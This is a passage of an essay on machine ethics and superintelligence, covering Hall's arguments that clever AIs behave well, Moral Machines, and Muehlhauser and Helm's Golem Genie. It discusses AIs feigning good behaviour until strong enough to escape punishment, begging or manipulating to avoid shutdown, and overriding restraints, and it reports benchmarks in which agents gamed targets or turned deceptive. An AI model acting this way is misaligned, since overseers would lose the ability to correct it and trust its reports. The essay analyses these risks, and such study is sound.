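Hall offers three more reasons to think that clever agents behave well. One is that human criminality has a strong negative correlation with IQ, but he adds that nearly all career criminals are also poor, so poverty might explain part of it. Clever people can also usually earn more by honest work than by stealing, but this would not apply to an AI that could steal safely. Peter objects that one clever criminal, such as Mao, can do more harm than a great many dull ones. The worst case therefore matters more than the average with superintelligent AIs.

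He also argues from 2006 World Bank figures that divide a country's wealth per person into natural resources, produced capital such as factories and roads, and an intangible remainder.

| Countries | Wealth per person | Share from nature | Share from produced capital | Intangible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | about $7,500 | 26% | 16% | 59% |
| Middling | about $27,600 | 13% | 19% | 68% |
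| Rich | about $439,000 | 2% | 17% | 80% |

People in rich countries have about 58 times as much wealth as people in poor ones, and 80 per cent of it is intangible. According to Hall, roughly half of the intangible part is education and skills, and the other half is the value of institutions, including the rule of law. He concludes that lying, cheating and stealing are profitable only in the very short term.

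The figures support a narrower conclusion, that a *society* does better when its members are honest. A thief has more to steal in a rich country, and courts and police exist because honesty doesn't always benefit the individual. Wealth may also be partly a cause of honesty, since rich countries can afford better courts. AIs clever enough to see the benefits of institutions may well build them for one another, but it doesn't follow that people would have any standing in them.

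The argument from long life is better. An AI need not expect to die, and Hall remarks that "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". If a crime has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered each year, a human criminal with 40 years to live has about a 67 per cent chance of getting away with it, while an AI that lives for a thousand years has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. In the lecture, Hall adds that being surrounded by other intelligent minds makes discovery even more likely, so a long planning horizon encourages honesty.

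The risk of being found out deters a wrongdoer only if others can still punish them by then. If the crime makes the AI strong enough to ignore its accusers, it has nothing to fear from being discovered a thousand years later. A patient AI that expected to become that strong one day would also have a good reason to behave well until then, and people watching it could not easily tell this from honesty.

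### Widgets, doohickeys and sunlight

Hall argues that AIs would want to deal with *humans* because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In an hour, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys, which are more complicated, while your neighbour Joe can make one of either. Over an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. You then trade him 12 widgets for all eight doohickeys.

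You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone, so you have saved half an hour. Joe ends up with 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours, so he has saved four. A doohickey takes you as long to make as two widgets but takes Joe only as long as one, so any price between one and two widgets leaves both of you better off. You would both still gain if you were a thousand times faster at both tasks, which is why Hall thinks that AIs will always gain by trading with people.

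The arithmetic is right, but it compares trading with Joe only to leaving him alone. Suppose you can copy yourself, as an AI can, and could use Joe's bench. A copy of you there would make 64 extra widgets a day, while trading with him gains you half an hour, or four widgets. Unless a copy costs about 60 widgets a day more to run than Joe does, you do better by taking the bench. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the general point that nobody has to trade with people whose labour or resources they can simply take.

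Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave us that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. The sum is trivial to Arnault, but that doesn't mean he will send it. People couldn't trade for the light either, because a superintelligence could probably use it to make more of what it wants than people could. Similarly, European settlers in America could have traded with Native Americans, but Native American labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land. An AI that cared about people would leave them the light to protect them, whatever the economics.

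Even if no one takes anything from Joe, he may not earn enough to live on. In the example, the most you would pay for his day's work is 16 widgets, since you could make his eight doohickeys yourself in two hours. If he needs 20 widgets' worth of food a day, he starves even though he gains from trade. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar limit in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a model of an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages there converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, meaning what that power could earn in another use. If computing becomes cheap relative to food and land, wages buy less of both.

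Economists disagree about whether this will happen. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, observes that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation but argues that human-level AI could break the pattern. *AGI will not make labor worthless* defends human wages but concedes that comparative advantage guarantees people work, not enough pay to live on. It relies instead on humans being far from perfect substitutes for AIs, and on people who own AIs spending their gains on things that other people make. That is a reasonable hope if people still own the AIs, but one worry among Friendly AI theorists is that they may not.

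Hall could reply that AIs will start out in a modern economy with property law. AIs that depend on secure property among themselves might prefer not to weaken it by robbing people. This seems to be the best defence of his trade argument, though it depends more on law than on comparative advantage. But the settlers respected each other's property while they took other people's land, so robbing outsiders doesn't always make property less secure within a group.

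### Selfish companies, selfish machines

In the other half of "The Bad News", Hall expected AIs built by companies to be aggressive, opportunistic and selfish, and military ones to have different but equally disturbing motives. *In praise of hybrid AI* (Wood, 2010) describes another example from the book, in which computers programmed to maximise their owners' profits could end up destroying the economy. No one in this example intends harm, but the computers take the profit motive, which usually works well, to an extreme.

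Evolution could make this worse. Hall says in the lecture that as long as engineers choose which designs to copy, the pressure is for machines to work better. But once AIs help with design, one that favours its own ideas will have more descendants than one that doesn't. Yudkowsky argued that this need not happen. If people select AIs by how well they solve set problems, an AI that solves them to help people scores as well as a selfish one, so selfishness brings no advantage. This argument assumes that people do the selecting.

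Hall and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI is selfish to begin with. Hall argued that any goal implies self-interest, because two agents with different goals will each prefer to control a resource themselves, even if both want the good of humanity. Yudkowsky thought that evolution had added self-valuing to human minds, and that an AI without it would not be suppressing anything. If such an AI broke its toe, it would walk carefully because it needed to cross other rooms later. Both can be right, since wanting resources for a purpose doesn't require caring about oneself. But the AI's motive may make little difference to people who need the same resources.

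Hall seems to have warmed to self-interest over time. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss complained in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* that Hall's earlier essay, also called *Ethics for Machines* (2000), condemned self-interest. By 2007 Hall considered it both bad news and a useful invariant. He argued that a creature that doesn't care what happens to it is hard to punish, so self-interest gives the community "both a carrot and a stick". The community must still be strong enough to use the stick.

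### Can intelligence and good goals come apart?

These arguments rest on Hall's belief that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter. Forty thousand years ago, he writes, humans had essentially the same genes as we do but lived in tribes of a few hundred that were more or less constantly at war. He attributes the near-peace that now exists across whole continents to a change in ideas. He concludes that ethics and science are in a strong sense the same thing, a store of knowledge that many generations have built up, and that AIs will add to it faster than we can.

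The opposing view, now called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, knowing more helps an agent achieve its final goals without changing them. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to kindness. An AI might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises Fox's point that the useful kind of benevolence results from other people's power to monitor, punish and reward, which we may not have over a superintelligence.

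Hall's history doesn't refute the thesis, because the people in it already had sympathy, shame and a sense of fairness. Better ideas may have led them to extend these feelings to more people, but that is little evidence of what knowledge would do to a mind without them. Hall evidently accepts that a machine could be cleverer than any human and have no conscience, since he uses the phrase "superhuman psychopath" for such a machine.

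Hall's best reply is more modest and comes from his comparison with children. Evolution can't predict what society a baby will be born into, so it prepares the baby for the nastiest one, and parents spend years undoing the result. Hall says we can reverse this with AIs, which can start out nice and learn selfishness and revenge only if they need to. Greater intelligence then has to preserve and refine good goals, not create them. Fox and Shulman could accept most of this, since it relies on deliberate design. The remaining dispute is whether competition will favour the nice AIs over the selfish ones that Hall expects companies and armies to build. His case that it will depends on Axelrod's result holding between very unequal players.

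### What current models show

Experiments on current systems bear on part of this. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes tests of AI agents that can meet a performance target by breaking a rule, which is close to Hall's worry about corporate AIs. Graders score each run for misconduct, and a score of 3 or more counts as unsafe. To test the effect of greater ability, the researchers compared smaller and larger models from the same families. One pair was OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The other was Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters and a much larger proprietary version, compared on 80 cases.

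The researchers found that scale had no fixed effect on safety. In some cases the smaller model behaved safely and the larger one used its extra ability to game the target. In others the larger model foresaw the harm a shortcut would do, refused to take it and reported that it had missed the target. They conclude that ability amplifies whichever consideration most strongly shapes the model's plan. This counts against the claim that smarter machines behave better, but it fits Hall's modest reply quite well. The comparison assumes that the models in each family had the same kind of training, which outsiders can't easily check for proprietary models.

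*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives a more controlled result. It studies emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more widely. Such training can also make a model less capable, so the study tested whether lost ability explained the bad behaviour. Models that lost more ability tended to behave worse, as Hall would expect, but the correlations were weak, at −0.27 for making things up, −0.16 for deception, −0.07 for flattery and −0.04 for discrimination.

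They then paired each model trained on harmful examples with a control that was trained similarly on different text and had a similar change in ability. On average, bad behaviour rose by 0.261 in the first group and fell by 0.023 in the controls. So two models of about equal ability can behave quite differently because of what they were trained on. This is a small-scale example of the orthogonality thesis, although it also supports Hall's insistence on giving AIs good values at the start. Neither study tests invariants, because none of the models was redesigning itself. A direct test would have AIs with known values train their successors for several generations, then check which values survived.

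### Better than us

If AIs did keep their good traits, Hall expected them to surpass us morally. They could read all of moral philosophy and learn directly from one another's experience. They could lack the deference to authority that Stanley Milgram demonstrated in 1963, when ordinary people proved willing to inflict pain because a scientist told them to. Hall also thought people were very good at deceiving themselves, because the easiest way to lie convincingly is to believe the lie. Psychologists at Newcastle University found that an honesty box for coffee took in nearly three times as much money in weeks when the price list carried a picture of eyes instead of flowers. Hall inferred that fairly crude cues switch human honesty on and off, and that machines needn't work that way.

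In the 2006 lecture, Hall thought it reasonable to expect that in 50 years AIs would be "essentially the only really moral creatures" and that humans would learn morals from them. Beyond AI extends this idea, saying that if we turn out to be the least honest and most selfish of thinking creatures by our own standards, AIs might refuse to deal with us, "and we would deserve it".

Here Hall differs from the Friendly AI theorists, who want machines whose goals are good for humans. His machines would be good by a standard that humans might not meet. He hopes they will teach us and many people, perhaps most, will work hard enough to earn their company, but he doesn't say what would happen to the rest.

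## Moral Machines: near-term design first, the singularity in the last chapter

Hall wrote mainly about machines cleverer than people, but Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) begins with software that is far less clever than people and already acts without asking them. Such programs approve financial transactions, drive trains and help to control power grids. Wallach and Allen call them "ethically blind" because they choose what to do without any moral reasoning. Most of the book is about how engineers might change that, and the singularity comes up in the twelfth and last chapter.

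### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen place technologies on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. According to a Yale Scientific article on Wallach's work, autonomy is what a device has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity depends on the inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. A thermostat can sense temperature and turn on a furnace or a fan, but temperature isn't a moral consideration, so the thermostat is only a small step up from the hammer.

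Machines low on both scales have at best operational morality. Their designers have foreseen every situation and chosen a response to each, so all the ethical decisions belong to the designers and users. The tablet robot has operational morality if it follows a fixed rule, such as asking again after an hour and calling the doctor after two refusals. It needs functional morality in cases its designers didn't foresee. For example, if the woman refuses because the tablets have started to make her sick, the rule doesn't cover sickness, so the robot itself must pick out what matters morally and weigh it. Full moral agency is at the far end of both scales, and Wallach and Allen don't claim that any existing robot is near it.

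Autonomy and sensitivity can grow separately. A trading program might make thousands of deals a second with no information about who loses by them, while a program that advises a hospital's ethics committee might weigh patients' wishes carefully but have no power to act. The trading program is more dangerous, which is why Wallach and Allen begin with finance, power grids and robots that will soon care for the elderly. In all of these, machines' autonomy has grown faster than their sensitivity to the harm they might do. One of the book's examples is the 2003 blackout in the United States, when software and control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to step in.

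Tony Beavers, in his review *Moral Machines*, contrasts a toaster that catches fire and burns down a house with a control system that shuts down a power plant. The toaster is defective, and the engineer is probably to blame if anyone is. The control system may be working as designed and still do harm, because nobody foresaw how a large number of such systems would behave together.

Engineers had an understandable reason for seldom including moral decisions among a project's goals. According to *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, they were still struggling to build robots that could cross a room without bumping into the walls. The article treats sensitivity to moral considerations as an extension of engineers' ordinary concern with safety. This is a modest way to introduce morality into engineering, and it is practical because engineers already accept that their products should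 be safe.

The scales can also describe a superintelligence. Hall's "superhuman psychopath" would have about as much autonomy as a machine can have and no ethical sensitivity. But the scales describe a machine at one moment. Designers can safely assume that a train will stay roughly where they placed it on the scales after they test and release it. An AI that rewrote itself could quickly move far up the autonomy scale, and the scales don't show whether its ethical sensitivity would keep up.

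### Top-down, bottom-up and the way from here to there

Wallach and Allen ask whether the world needs artificial moral agents, whether people want computers to make moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should build such agents. They spend most of the book on the last question.

One problem with the top-down approach is that people's moral judgments don't follow any simple theory. Wallach illustrates this with a runaway train in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*. Most people would switch the train onto a side track to save five workers, even though it would then kill one. But only a small percentage would push a large man off a bridge to stop the train, although this would also kill one person and save five. A robot that only counts lives would treat the two cases alike. Wallach adds that the robot might instead jump off the bridge itself.

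The other problem is the amount of calculation. If the tablet robot can let the matter go, ask again or call the doctor once an hour, it has 3¹² possible plans over 12 hours, or 531,441. If the woman can react to each step in two ways, the day can go in more than two billion ways (6¹²). Good programs avoid examining most of these, but a robot in a real home would have far more than three options, and it would also need to know how each outcome would affect her. Wallach and Allen conclude that top-down theories are unworkable for decisions a machine must make in real time.

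A bottom-up designer lets the robot try things, rewards it for good behaviour and hopes that it learns. In 2009 Wallach thought that existing learning algorithms couldn't match even very young children. Wallach and Allen also warn that moral habits evolved in a simulated world may not work in the physical one. They therefore favour hybrids that combine theory with learning, and would add what Wallach calls supra-rational faculties, including emotions, social skill and an understanding that other people have their own beliefs and intentions. The tablet robot might need these to tell a refusal from a joke.

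This approach explains their impatience with predictions about the singularity. In a talk given in December 2008, Wallach (2010) grants that some people predict a singularity and asks, "how do we get from here to there?" He thinks it isn't enough to project that human-level AI will arrive one day, because somebody has to work out how a machine could represent a moral rule, recognise a face or learn from a mistake. Engineers can work on each of these problems now.

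That is a good reply to forecasters who extend a curve of computing power to 2045 and conclude that a machine will have a mind by then, but a weaker one to Good, because in his argument humans need to build only the first machine that designs better machines. If he was right, human engineers would no longer choose each step during the most important part of the development.

### Six ways to keep robots from doing harm

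Shortly before the book came out, Wallach and Allen (2008) posted six strategies on their blog for limiting the harm that robots might do. The strategies were for systems "built today, or in the near future". They wrote that engineers were far from building anything to rival human intelligence or threaten human existence, and that nobody could know whether such systems were possible. They rated the likelihood of success for five of the six strategies.

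| Strategy | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep machines out of situations where nobody can predict the results of their actions | Extremely low | Engineers already build systems that they can't always predict, and customers want more of them |
| Keep dangerous weapons away from machines | Too late | Cruise missiles and Predator drones already exist |
| Program in rules, such as the Ten Commandments or Asimov's laws | Moderate | Rules conflict, but they can work in very limited settings |
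| Program in a single principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number | Moderate | Philosophers dispute every such principle, and applying one takes a great deal of knowledge and computing power |
| Educate the robot like a child | Promising | It needs a few technological breakthroughs |
| Build in empathy, emotions and the ability to read social cues | None | These would improve the rules, principles and education, but aren't enough alone |

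Some ratings in the table reflect whether people would adopt a strategy, and others reflect how well it would work. Keeping machines in predictable situations would work very well, but it scores "extremely low" because it would mean halting the development of computers and robots immediately, which people won't do. Asimov's laws score "moderate" because of how well they would work once built in. For example, a robot that obeyed them would have no simple way to know that it shouldn't stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient.

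Wallach and Allen evidently thought it was futile to hold technology back, writing that commercial and military pressures "make this train hard to derail". They were slightly more hopeful about weapons. They mention a South African robotic cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14, and they thought it might still be possible to restrict which weapons robots carry and where. Vinge expected competition to defeat safety rules, but Wallach and Allen treat it as a reason to build moral faculties into the products that companies are going to sell anyway. This works where customers can see the difference, for example when a service robot upsets the people it looks after. A company has less reason to pay for moral faculties when the harm falls on strangers, as with a trading program.

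Wallach and Allen expected computer scientists to spend the next five to ten years building systems for limited settings such as finance, medicine and the home. Developers could try different approaches in each setting and then combine the most successful ones in more sophisticated robots. This described the following decade fairly well, but engineers built the later general-purpose models differently. They trained one system on text from almost every setting and then tried to teach it how to behave. This most resembles educating a child, the strategy that Wallach and Allen rightly called promising. Their list doesn't mention the risk that a robot can learn bad lessons as readily as good ones, as happens in emergent misalignment.

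### Headlines from the future

In his 2008 talk at a colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons", Wallach read aloud from chapter 12, "Dangers, Rights, and Responsibilities", because he thought it would interest that audience most. The chapter opens with eight invented headlines. Some, such as "Robots March on Washington Demanding Their Civil Rights", present robots as victims or claimants. In others, a trading bot amasses a fortune in the currency market, a computer wins the Nobel Prize in Literature and a robot army faces charges of genocide. The headline closest to a runaway AI has the UN debating a ban on AI that replicates itself, which concerns copying rather than self-improvement.

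Wallach and Allen ask whether such headlines will appear this century or are only material for science fiction writers. They describe Kurzweil and Hans Moravec as talking "enthusiastically" about machines cleverer than humans and about people living for ever by uploading their minds to computers. They note that these predictions put human-level AI at around 2020–50 and rest on the assumptions that the mind is a kind of computer and that Moore's law, under which processing power doubles about every 18 months, will continue for decades.

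If computing power doubles every 18 months, a computer of 2020 would be about 160 times as powerful as one of 2009, and a computer of 2050 about 170 million times as powerful. Forecasters whose range includes both dates are admitting that they don't know, to within a factor of a million, how much computing power a mind needs. Wallach and Allen could have raised this objection, but in the opening passage they only report the assumptions. Two years after the book, Allen was blunter, writing, "I am skeptical about the Singularity".

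Wallach and Allen end the opening passage by complaining that articles on building moral decision-making into machines are "a drop in the proverbial bucket" compared with the writing on speculative future scenarios. They give no count, but this was probably true in 2009, when science fiction and popular futurism had a long head start. The imbalance is a fair reason to do more work on the tablet robot, but it has no bearing on whether any of the speculative scenarios is likely. Even if most of the writing on those scenarios is bad, some of it may contain good arguments.

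It is also unclear where Friendly AI belongs in this comparison. In the talk, Wallach says that *Moral Machines* is the first book to map a field known by several names, including machine ethics, robo-ethics and "friendly AI". He gives a similar list in *The Conscience Of The Machine*. Such lists were common. *Safety Engineering for AGI* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) lists Friendly AI with ten other labels, from cyborg ethics to robot rights. Yudkowsky's work was part of the small, neglected literature if Friendly AI is another name for machine ethics, but part of the much larger one if it belongs with Kurzweil and Moravec.

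Yudkowsky's problem hardly arises for a robot that can't rewrite itself. But like Wallach and Allen, he was trying to design something, while Kurzweil was mostly making predictions.

### The singularity and friendliness

Wallach describes the first of the chapter's three parts as covering the singularity and the challenge of ensuring that AI at least as intelligent as humans "will be friendly to human considerations". In a 2009 review on the blog Bayesian Investor, a critic who found the book "complacent" about superhuman AI paraphrases two further points about superhuman AI and Friendly AI, which he attributes to Wallach and Allen.

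According to the reviewer, Wallach and Allen mention, without necessarily endorsing, an argument that any AI would value humans because their diverse ideas would help it search the space of possible ideas. The argument resembles Hall's argument from trade, with ideas in place of goods, and has similar weaknesses. The reviewer asks what would stop an AI from tampering with human minds to make them more diverse, and an AI that valued only the diversity would have no reason to ask permission.

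The argument also justifies keeping very few people. Suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of thinking of something the AI would miss. The chance that at least one of a thousand people would think of it is 99.996 per cent, so the AI would gain almost nothing from the other billions. Rarer ideas would justify keeping more people, but an AI that wanted variety could also build minds unlike its own, and these might cost less to run than humans cost to feed. Diversity gives an AI a reason to consult us while it still has something to learn from us, but that reason would weaken as it learned.

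The reviewer also reports that Wallach and Allen wonder whether advocates of Friendly AI are trying to calm fears about the risks of AI. The reviewer had instead seen these advocates consistently try to make AI researchers more worried. Yudkowsky's writing supports the reviewer, since it includes a story about an AI that kills everyone to prove a theorem.

The suspicion may come from confusing two groups. Allen wrote in 2011 that the techno-optimists among believers in the singularity expect the machines to be essentially friendly to humans. That is roughly Kurzweil's position, not Yudkowsky's, though the reassuring name of Yudkowsky's project did not make this clear.

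Wallach came closest to Yudkowsky's problem in the 2009 article with the runaway train, where he asked whether society can ensure that advanced AI will be friendly and, if it can't, whether to ban AI research. He also reasoned that future robots might want to override their restraints, so designers should build moral tendencies into a system's foundations rather than add them later. Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion in 2001 from the premise that no one can coerce a self-modifying AI.

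Wallach does not develop it. Two paragraphs later he writes that themes bordering on science fiction "often mask more immediate considerations", and he treats the fear that superior robots will threaten humanity as a sign of a wider fear that science is out of control. That may well explain why the fear is popular, but it doesn't show whether such robots would be dangerous, since people can fear a real danger for poor reasons.

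### Liability and rights

In the second part of the chapter, Wallach and Allen ask whether courts could hold a robot responsible for its actions and whether a robot could have rights. They call both questions "futuristic compared to the aims of this book", but say they don't want to ignore a discussion others have started.

Wallach and Allen approach responsibility through the punishments that people have used on one another. Pain punishes only an agent that can feel it, prison only one that values its freedom, and a fine only one that can own property. If machines never meet any of these conditions, holding them directly accountable makes no sense. Wallach and Allen think their project would still be viable, because an artificial moral agent could make good decisions without being responsible for them, just as a chess program can win a tournament without deserving credit.

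This is one of the best points in the chapter, and it also applies to superintelligence. Hall hoped that self-interest would make AIs easier to punish, and the list of punishments shows how much like us a machine must be for punishment to work. Whether people can punish a machine matters less if it is built to decide well, as Wallach and Allen recommend. But then everything depends on how well it is built, because courts can't serve as a backup.

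Wallach and Allen expect robot rights to come slowly, as animal rights have. Scientists who experiment on animals must already justify any pain they cause. If engineers give robots something like a capacity for pain, Wallach expects calls for review boards to oversee research on them. He also mentions the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that nobody should ever build such a capacity. Marriage may be among the first rights that legislatures consider, because humans would have a direct interest in it. In 2007 the University of Maastricht had awarded David Levy a doctorate for a thesis predicting that people would come to see sophisticated robots as suitable spouses. A robot spouse might have few rights at first, but Wallach and Allen expect demands for it to inherit property and to make medical decisions for an incapacitated partner.

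*Moral Machines* also asks what to do if a robot begs "in a plaintive voice" not to be turned off. The book questions whether the robot really wants what it asks for, since a programmer can make any machine say such things. A Friendly AI theorist would worry for a different reason. A machine with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards, and it might learn that begging works. So the plea could come from a moral patient, a mere recording, or a system manipulating its owner, and kindness is the right response only to the moral patient.

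### Embrace, reject or regulate

In the third part, "Embrace, Reject, or Regulate", Wallach and Allen predict that political factors will do more than theories of machine intelligence to settle questions of accountability and rights. They take an example from Peter Norvig of Google, who imagines that robots drive half the cars on American highways and that deaths fall from about 42,000 a year to 31,000. He asks whether the makers of the cars will get a reward or ten thousand lawsuits.

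In Norvig's example, if human drivers cause half as many deaths when they drive half the cars, they account for 21,000 of the 31,000 deaths and the robots for 10,000. The robots are therefore about twice as safe as people, but every death they cause could still end in court. Wallach and Allen are not very worried, because makers of drugs that save many people but kill a few face the same difficulty, and existing laws, regulations and insurance deal with it tolerably well. This works because the harms are small and frequent enough for courts and insurers to learn from them, so it would not work for an accident that killed everyone.

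They also expect legislatures to face demands to restrict AI research, or to ban the development of sophisticated AI outright, long before anyone considers giving robots rights. Legislators, they say, will have difficulty separating the social problems that need attention from "issues that are based on speculative projections". This framing divides problems into real and speculative ones and has legislators set the speculative ones aside. Under Yudkowsky's rule that stakes count alongside probabilities, legislators would instead ask how bad the speculative outcome would be and how early anyone would need to act to prevent it. Wallach later wrote a book on controlling emerging technologies, *A Dangerous Master*.

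### Space, argument and advice

*Moral Machines* gives the singularity little space. Chapter 12 starts on page 189, and the epilogue, Wallach and Allen's *(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics* (2009), takes up pages 215 to 218. The chapter therefore has at most 26 pages, or about an eighth of the book. If its three parts are of similar length, the singularity gets eight or nine pages, about 4 per cent of the book. The epilogue is about what building moral machines can teach people about human ethics, which Wallach and Allen evidently thought was a better subject to end on.

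The passages that Wallach read out contain little argument about the merits of the idea. They identify what Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts depend on without testing it, and they don't cover how fast an AI could improve itself, which took up most of a chapter in Hall. The argument from diversity does address what a superhuman AI would want, but it offers only weak grounds for reassurance. Speculating about the motives of Friendly AI advocates doesn't help to settle whether they are right.

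The book's advice would hardly change without the singularity. Engineers would still need functional morality for trains and power grids, the hybrid approach would still look best, and courts would still have to deal with Norvig's cars. The exception would be Wallach's remark about building morality into the foundations, which is a single sentence in the article, not the book.

All this suggests that *Moral Machines* mainly deferred the question of superintelligence, on the stated ground that present machines need attention first and the rest is speculation. The label "friendly AI" suggests that the book also partly absorbed the question into near-term design, as if a designer who solved the tablet robot's problems would already be working on Yudkowsky's. Wallach and Allen don't argue for that in the passages Wallach read, and the later part of the path from present machines to superintelligent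 ones is too sketchy to show it. Some readers thought the book had not given Friendly AI researchers their due, and *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI* records that Wallach and Allen later published a reply.

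## The dispute over whether Moral Machines neglected Friendly AI

Some critics of *Moral Machines* thought that a book about making machines moral should have said more about Friendly AI, since Friendly AI researchers worried about the machines that could do the most harm. A more serious complaint is that methods for making weak machines behave well will fail in very powerful ones. Readers can make up for the omission by also reading Yudkowsky, but if the methods don't scale, the book could leave engineers wrongly thinking they are on the way to a safe superintelligence.

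Muehlhauser and Helm make the fullest case about scaling in their 2012 chapter for the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They criticize any moral theory that a programmer might give to a superintelligent machine, which includes much of what machine ethicists had proposed. They do not attack *Moral Machines* itself, and they cite it for the point that a rule against harming humans is no help when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone.

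### A genie that follows orders exactly

Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that promises to return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce with great precision throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has a set ready that covers every possible situation, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone mentions. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told, and so might polish a dish until it is as thin as paper.

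The genie is dangerous because it combines "superpower" with "literalness". Its superpower lets it reach its goals by very efficient methods that no human would expect. Its literalness means that it acts only on precise statements of rules and values, without the common sense that people use to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm think a superintelligent machine would probably have both properties. They call it a "machine superoptimizer" because the word "intelligence" makes people think of good qualities such as honesty. They assume only that the machine is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever those are.

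Philosophers have found an unwelcome consequence in every well-known moral theory. For example, a strict duty to keep promises could require you to walk past a car crash victim because you had promised to meet someone for lunch. Philosophers in a seminar can respond by revising the theory, but the genie would not allow revisions.

### One rule in two machines

Hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most pleasure, shows how the problem arises. Suppose a care robot uses this theory to decide how an elderly woman will spend her evening. It estimates how much pleasure each option would give her and picks the one with the highest score. The scores below are invented.

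| Option | Pleasure score | Can the care robot do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her in silence | 2 | Yes |
| Play the radio | 5 | Yes |
| Ring her daughter | 8 | Yes |
| Alter her brain so that lying still gives her maximum pleasure | 10 | No |

The robot rings her daughter. Its theory may be wrong, since people care about more than pleasure, but this does little harm because every action available to the robot is one a decent carer might take. The designers made most of the moral decisions when they chose what the robot could do.

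A superoptimizer can choose any option in the table. According to the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine could use advanced drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to whatever experience was easiest to provide, such as lying on the ground. The woman's evening would then score higher on the machine's measure, even though she would never speak to her daughter again.

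If the rule counts pleasure in any mind, supporting people is an inefficient way to raise the score. Suppose that keeping one person comfortable for a day takes 1,000 units of energy and scores 8 points, while a tiny digital mind that replays a single pleasant moment takes one unit and scores 10. With a million units, the machine could support 1,000 people for 8,000 points or run a million tiny minds for 10 million, so it would fill its surroundings with tiny minds.

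Both machines follow the same rule but have different options. Testing the robot for years in people's homes would not reveal the problem, because the robot would never have the option that goes wrong. Switching to another theory doesn't necessarily help. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that if the goal is to satisfy people's desires, it may be easier for a machine to change those desires than to build a world that satisfies them, especially since different people's desires often conflict.

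### Rules, examples and hybrids

Muehlhauser and Helm argue, much as Yudkowsky had in 2001, that a machine could delete a rule imposed from outside its goals, or build another machine without it. A ban on brain surgery, which would be an engineer's first idea, has this weakness. A rule inside the goals has to be precise, and "do not harm humans" isn't. If the programmer defines harm as a pattern of pain signals in the brain, the machine could again satisfy the rule by altering brains.

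The bottom-up alternative is to train the machine on examples of good conduct. Muehlhauser and Helm warn that it may learn a coincidence instead of the principle, and they repeat a well-known story about the US army. Researchers trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest, and it worked until they tried it on new photographs. All the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Yudkowsky notes that the story may be apocryphal.

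Allen described a better-documented example in Carnegie Council's podcast *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines?* (May 2022). Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI (no connection with Colin Allen) trained on human moral judgments, gave verdicts on situations that users typed in. When a user wrote that someone was mashing potatoes "violently" to feed their children, Delphi called it wrong, but it called genocide acceptable if that saved a certain number of people. It had apparently learned to react to certain words. Allen also got it to judge that releasing a system like itself on the internet was unacceptable.

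Mistakes of this kind matter far more when a machine has many options. Suppose a trained system misjudges one action in 10,000. A robot choosing among ten actions has about a 0.1 per cent chance of misjudging any of them. A superoptimizer that considers a billion actions will misjudge about 100,000, and if some of those look better than any good action, it will choose one of them.

Muehlhauser and Helm make a strong case against using either method alone, but Wallach and Allen had also rejected that and recommended hybrids. Allen complained in the podcast that Delphi's designers never considered one. Muehlhauser and Helm don't examine hybrids either, although they invite readers to put other designs through the same test. A hybrid could well do better, since an explicit principle against mass killing would have caught Delphi's verdict on genocide. If the rules and the trained part each missed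 one bad action in 10,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same action only once in 100 million. They would still both miss about ten in a billion, so combining the methods would make failure much rarer but wouldn't make a superoptimizer safe.

Literalness is the more doubtful part of the genie comparison. It fits programs that do only what their code specifies, but language models can now usually interpret vague instructions correctly. This makes the golem's mistake with the dish less likely, though a machine that understands what people want might still not pursue it.

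Muehlhauser and Helm propose giving the machine the values that people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. This is a version of what Yudkowsky called humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004. They admit that nobody knows whose values to extrapolate, whether different people's values would converge, or whether any computer could do the calculation. When Muehlhauser posted an early draft of their paper online, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'* (2012), one reader complained, as Wallach and Allen could have, that it spent a long time on the problem and very little on what a solution would look like.

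### Allen and Wallach's reply

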